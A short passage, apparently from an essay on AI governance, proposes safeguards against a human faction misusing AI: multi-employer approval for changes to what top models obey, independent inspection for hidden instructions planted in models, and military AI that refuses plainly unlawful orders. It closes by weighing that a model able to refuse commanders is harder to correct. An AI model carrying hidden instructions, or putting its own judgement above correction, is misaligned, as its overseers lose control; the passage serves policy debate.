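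Protections against a human faction need to apply to leaders as well as outsiders. A developer could require several people with different employers to approve any change to what its most capable models will obey, and have independent inspectors check for hidden instructions in them. Military AI could be designed to refuse plainly unlawful orders, as soldiers must. But a model that can refuse its commanders is also harder to correct if its judgement is bad.
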